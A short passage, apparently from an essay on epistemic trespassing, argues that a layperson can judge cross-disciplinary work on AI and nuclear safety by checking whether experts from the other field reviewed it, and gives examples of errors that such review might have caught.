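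A layperson can most easily check whether someone from the other field read the work before it came out. Even a minister with no training in either subject can look for this in a paper's acknowledgements. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassing is justified more often than most philosophers allow, provided the trespasser also knows how and to whom to defer. A colleague from the other side would probably have caught several of the errors in this dispute. Campos had comments from a lab co-founder, but a reactor engineer could have corrected his use of the core damage figure. The York researchers could have fixed their footnote about stolen weights by asking someone who runs such models. The check isn't foolproof. Goemans and colleagues did ask for comments from the other field, but Bloomfield's help didn't prevent the gap that the York researchers later found in their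 template.
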